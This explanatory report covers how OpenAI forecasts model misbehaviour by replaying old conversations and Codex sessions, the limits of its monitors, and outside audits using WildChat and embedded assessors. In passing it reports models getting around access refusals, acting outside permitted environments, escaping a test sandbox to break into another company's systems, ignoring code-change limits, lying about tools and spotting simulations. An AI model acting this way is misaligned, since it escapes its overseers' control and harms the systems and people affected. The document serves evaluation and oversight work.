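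The GPT-5.6 result is worse despite all four aids. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better than GPT-5.4 at detecting mistakes. It may also have departed further from the original sessions when it did the work itself, so the simulator had to invent more. The later replay of GPT-6 Astra, again with Sol as the discriminator, gave almost the same result, 42.6%.

### What the discriminator could miss

Williams and colleagues used AI agents to improve the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, first making the simulator more convincing and then making the discriminator better at detecting it. This is a harder test for the simulator than a fixed discriminator would be. However, both were based on GPT-5.4, so they could easily miss the same mistakes.

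The two versions of the last turn also came from different agents. GPT-5.4 produced the real one and GPT-5.5 the simulated one. If the discriminator tended to judge more competent work to be real, it would often have chosen GPT-5.5's version even when the simulated tool responses were clumsy. Having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions would remove this difference.

An average near 50% can also hide clear differences in both directions. For example, the discriminator might always recognise the real version in database tasks but always mistake the simulated version for the real one in website tasks, because the invented pages are tidier than real ones. If the two kinds of task were equally common, it would pick the simulated version in exactly 50% of pairs, even though every pair contained a recognisable difference.

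A candidate model also has an advantage over the discriminator, which only reads a finished transcript. If the candidate finds a tool's response odd, it can run the command again, open a related file or query a second service for the same fact.

### Realistic responses and accurate forecasts

A simulated session can look realistic and still lead to a bad forecast. Suppose an agent asks for access to a protected folder. Refusing and granting the request would both look realistic, but only a refusal gives the agent a restriction to get around.

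Suppose a service refuses access in 1% of real sessions, and the agent improperly gets around 2% of those refusals. The true rate of this misbehaviour is then 20 per 100,000 sessions. If the simulator refuses access in only 0.2% of sessions, the forecast will be 4 per 100,000. The discriminator might never detect the error, because each response is plausible in its own session.

A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own Codex sessions and found that the replayed and real rates matched "just about, within error bars". This suggests that the simulated tools didn't greatly change how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved. But agreement within error bars is weak evidence when misbehaviour is rare and the error bars are wide. As with chats, replaying a model on its own sessions also can't reveal errors caused by prefixes from an older model.

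### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same Codex sessions and used a monitor to rate any misbehaviour in the last turn from 0 to 4. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. GPT-5.5 was forecast to be more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, and start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

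Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both reached it in 0.01% of the replays. In 120,000 sessions, that would be about 12 cases for each model. With so few cases, the measured rates of two models with the same true rate could differ by a factor of about two by chance, so the true rates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could still differ substantially.

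The monitor also has limits. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled level 3, and it rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. For 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, by removing each known category in turn and having the monitor rate the examples again. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most cases of a serious new fault. OpenAI said it was developing further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

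OpenAI has not published a comparison of the GPT-5.5 Codex forecast with how the model later behaved in employees' work. The chapter on internal Codex work in the GPT-5.6 card doesn't include one. (When OpenAI wrote in that card that a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts was infeasible, it was referring to the forecasts for ChatGPT.)

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for agents. The replay predicted that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely, and OpenAI says it saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real use. But OpenAI gives no figures for the agreement, and because it published the forecast and the outcome together, outsiders can't tell whether it settled on the forecast before seeing the outcome.

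Even an accurate forecast of how a model behaves when employees use it may not apply to customers. OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects made Sol more persistent and so more likely to overstep. They also have access to internal systems that customers don't. OpenAI therefore treats the Codex replays as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure of risk outside it.

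With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all tool use in the model's external deployment for misalignment. Those records could provide actual rates of misalignment to compare with a forecast for customers' use. The comparison would need some care, because when a safeguard blocks an action, the records can't show what the model would have done next.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistent tool responses can also reveal to a model that it is in a simulation. Newer models are better at spotting such flaws, so a simulator that was good enough for GPT-5.5 may not be good enough for a later model. OpenAI says it needs to keep checking whether replay results still predict behaviour in live use.

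### Failures that old sessions don't contain

Old sessions cover only the work that people thought the earlier model could do. Few people will ask an agent to work alone for three days if it usually gets stuck after an hour. Williams and colleagues caution that their results with the GPT-5 series don't show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

OpenAI encountered such a change in 2026 with an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the model got around restrictions and acted outside its permitted environment while employees were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. The company paused access, added safeguards and new tests based on what had gone wrong, and later restored limited access.

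A day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced a second incident. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, models not available to the public escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into another company's systems. The test was deliberately difficult, so a replay of ordinary work might never have included a comparable task.

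Replaying ChatGPT conversations would have been poor preparation for either incident, because a request for a recipe or a cover letter gives a model no restricted systems to break into. Old Codex sessions are closer to the work in the first incident, but earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new model often kept trying. The simulator therefore has no record of how the real systems would have responded to those further attempts.

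The tool simulator also can't reproduce a weakness that nobody knows about. If a real barrier has one, the simulator will probably respond as though the barrier worked, and the candidate model will fail to get through. A monitor could still flag the attempt, but the replay wouldn't show that the attempt would have succeeded or what the model would have done afterwards.

Long tasks are also harder to judge. OpenAI found that a series of steps can lead to something the user would never have approved, even when each step looks acceptable. Its new monitor therefore follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well as tasks became longer. Replaying a single turn would reveal this problem only if the turn was long enough for it to appear.

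A developer can include newer kinds of work by taking some prefixes from early use of the candidate itself. For both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mixed sessions from the previous model with sessions in which employees had used an unfinished version of the candidate. The employee sessions should be a better guide to what people will ask of the new model. But OpenAI can collect them only after giving employees access, so it can't use the replay to predict the initial risks of giving that access.

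OpenAI also used replay to test the new safeguards it added after the failures of its long-running model. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and let it try again with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. As with the Challenging Prompts, these situations can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original environments perfectly.

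## Public conversations and checks by outsiders

OpenAI makes the forecasts, runs the graders and measures the outcomes, using conversations that nobody outside the company can read. A public registration prevents OpenAI from changing its predictions later, but outsiders still have to trust its report of the outcomes. This matters even if everyone involved is honest. The team itself found the copying error in its registration, and outsiders had little chance of finding it because they couldn't count the replies.

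OpenAI can't simply publish its users' conversations, so it has tested whether outsiders could replay public ones instead. In November 2026 it also agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work from the inside.

### Who is in WildChat

The public conversations come from *WildChat* (2024), for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran two free chatbots from April 2023 to May 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on collecting and sharing their data, then confirm again. The researchers automatically removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and published 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

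These users differ from today's ChatGPT users in ways that could affect a forecast. About 22% of the data came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing and only 7% with a request about code. About 59% of all conversations had just one message and one reply. The data also includes very little of the work with tools that people now give to models.

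Sheahan and Carroll thought that people who agree to share their chats might avoid sensitive subjects, but the lack of accounts may have encouraged users to raise them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages, and nearly nine in ten of those were sexual. Some users also pasted in prompts from the internet that trick chatbots into ignoring their restrictions. Just 211 users sent one of these prompts 3,903 times, so a small group can strongly affect the rate of a rare misbehaviour.

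A newer edition of WildChat runs to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, left out the data from September 2024 onwards because it had huge spikes in activity that didn't look like conversation.

### Replaying old chats with new models

Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new ones. They compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with those in each model's real traffic. The mean multiplicative error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. The advantage of the private data is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.5× that OpenAI reports for its private forecasts is a median rather than a mean.

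WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to o3 and GPT-5. Across all five models, the correlation between the WildChat rates and the real rates was 0.65. Much of that could come from some kinds of misbehaviour being common and others rare, so they also ranked the models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which means that the WildChat rates reflect some real differences between models.

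Replaying old public conversations can reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the messages. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use. A sum someone typed in 2023 can trigger the behaviour if the replay gives the model a browser.

However, forecasts were generally much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and fabricated facts, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with their post's mean error of only 3.6× for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Since an error can't be smaller than 1×, the two figures can't come from the same kind of average. The larger figure may use unsmoothed rates, which can produce very large ratios when a rate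 is close to zero.

The way OpenAI sampled WildChat may have added to the errors. OpenAI used only the last message from each conversation, which it did not do in the private replays, so long conversations counted for less than they do in a rate per reply. An auditor could avoid this by sampling messages instead of conversations.

### Grading without the chain of thought

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for misalignment. Williams and colleagues therefore graded the WildChat replies again without it. The mean error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115). But the test covered so few categories that it could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

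The effect also varies between categories. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the mean error rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

Without the chain of thought, a grader can't reliably tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake. It may flag some honest mistakes and miss some fabrications. If these errors happen to cancel, the measured rate of fabrication will look accurate even though the grader has misjudged individual replies.

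### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether GPT-5.4 writes hateful replies more often than GPT-5.2. In real traffic it did, but the auditor has only the WildChat estimates. The estimates in this table are invented, and each is wrong by the average factor of 2.44:

| Hateful replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rates | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.2× higher |
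| Both estimates too high | 43.4 | 95.2 | 2.2× higher |
| GPT-5.2 too high, GPT-5.4 too low | 43.4 | 16.0 | 2.7× lower |

If WildChat users are more provocative than ChatGPT users, both estimates may be too high by the same factor, and the comparison is still correct. But if one estimate is too high and the other too low, the auditor reports a large fall when the real rate more than doubled. A significance test would support the wrong conclusion, because chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 43 flagged replies against 16. Replaying more of WildChat wouldn't fix the error, because it comes from the kind of conversations WildChat contains.

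Two estimates that are each off by 2.44× in opposite directions can differ by about 6× (2.44 × 2.44) even if the true rate hasn't changed, so an auditor would need a larger difference to be safe. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content between successive GPT-5 models, only the rise in extremism from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 was that large. It went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, and a sample of 100,000 replies is too small to measure rates that low. A smaller difference would be enough if both errors went in the same direction, but an accuracy of 63.9% suggests that an auditor can't count on that.

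WildChat is more useful for checking whether a developer's published rate is roughly right. In Sheahan and Carroll's comparison, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a developer reports 5 harassing replies per 100,000 and an auditor finds 500, the developer should have to explain the difference, but a finding of 15 would be within the expected error.

Because the conversations are public, an auditor can also publish the bad replies with the messages that led to them, so that others can judge whether the grader was right. OpenAI publishes only totals from its private conversations.

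But developers can train their models on public conversations. Zhao and colleagues offered WildChat partly as training material and used it to train a model. If regulators or customers judged models by their WildChat results, a developer could raise its model's score by training on those conversations without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

An auditor also needs access to the candidate model to make a forecast before release. Without it, the auditor can only test the model after release. Those tests can still provide information that the developer hasn't published, but too late for the release decision.

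### Other developers' models

WildChat's users were all talking to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether their conversations would predict the behaviour of other developers' models as well. They encourage other AI companies to find out, which would require comparing WildChat results with the companies' own private traffic.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. Because companies have different rules about forbidden content, they used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it classified as misaligned. They then compared their ranking of the models with published results from Petri, which uses made-up scenarios. For the 11 models in both sets of results, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

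The agreement is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions and handles uncertainty. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which could produce similar rankings even if the methods measure different things.

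An OpenAI model used as the judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Neither ranking shows how often the other companies' models misbehave with real users.

A more varied collection of conversations, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, might suit these models better. It contains a million conversations with 25 different models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). An auditor would still need a developer's actual rates of misbehavior after release to check how well the collection predicts them.

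*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) annotated 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for ways the AI had failed its users. It left out conversations labelled adversarial or explicit. That makes sense for studying everyday failures, but an auditor who replayed only the remaining conversations would probably underestimate how much disallowed content a model produces. The UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's coding sessions to study whether models could recognise tests. Other organisations could collect and replay sessions in the same way, though these would represent only their own staff's work.

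### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would work with it. The announcements, including OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi, describe these tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
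|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Selected models and unfinished versions, training data and results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
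| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from training and tests |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity | Faults that appear during training | Internal models and systems, in ways OpenAI has not described in detail |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain publicly how the conditions of the arrangement limited its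 work.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and controls the content of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce will also disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

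Critics say that this falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

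### Whether the assessors could check a forecast

The announced tasks of the four firms don't include comparing OpenAI's forecasts with what happened after release. An assessor would need the forecast and graders before release and a random sample of users' conversations afterwards to make that comparison. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's list of material for assessors includes "training and evaluation data" and monitoring systems. The evaluation data could include replayed conversations, but the list doesn't mention conversations with a released model.

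Transluce's task comes closest. If OpenAI includes deployment simulation among the selected tests, Transluce could read flagged replies together with their chains of thought and look for false alarms. That would help answer questions such as whether the rise in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 was real. But the ban on publishing results about internal models would probably stop Transluce from publishing a forecast before a release. In a longer assessment planned for early 2027, Transluce should also see how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

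Apollo might be able to check forecasts of how agents will misbehave, since it will investigate whether models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use. It could compare its findings with OpenAI's replays of employees' Codex sessions. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so OpenAI would have to agree to include those needed for the comparison.

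An assessor could properly check one forecast with much less access than an employee has. OpenAI could give the assessor a fixed copy of the forecast and the graders before release. Two or three weeks after release, the assessor could draw the sample, run the graders on OpenAI's computers and publish the totals. OpenAI already wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay needn't weaken the check, as long as the assessor measures the rates before OpenAI changes the model.

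Someone from outside OpenAI should also read a sample of the replies, because running its graders again would repeat their mistakes. Other AI tools may not be a good substitute for human readers. Two METR staff members and another researcher investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. People could manage to read a few hundred replies, but OpenAI would first have to settle whether users who let it use their chats to improve its models have also agreed to let outsiders read them.
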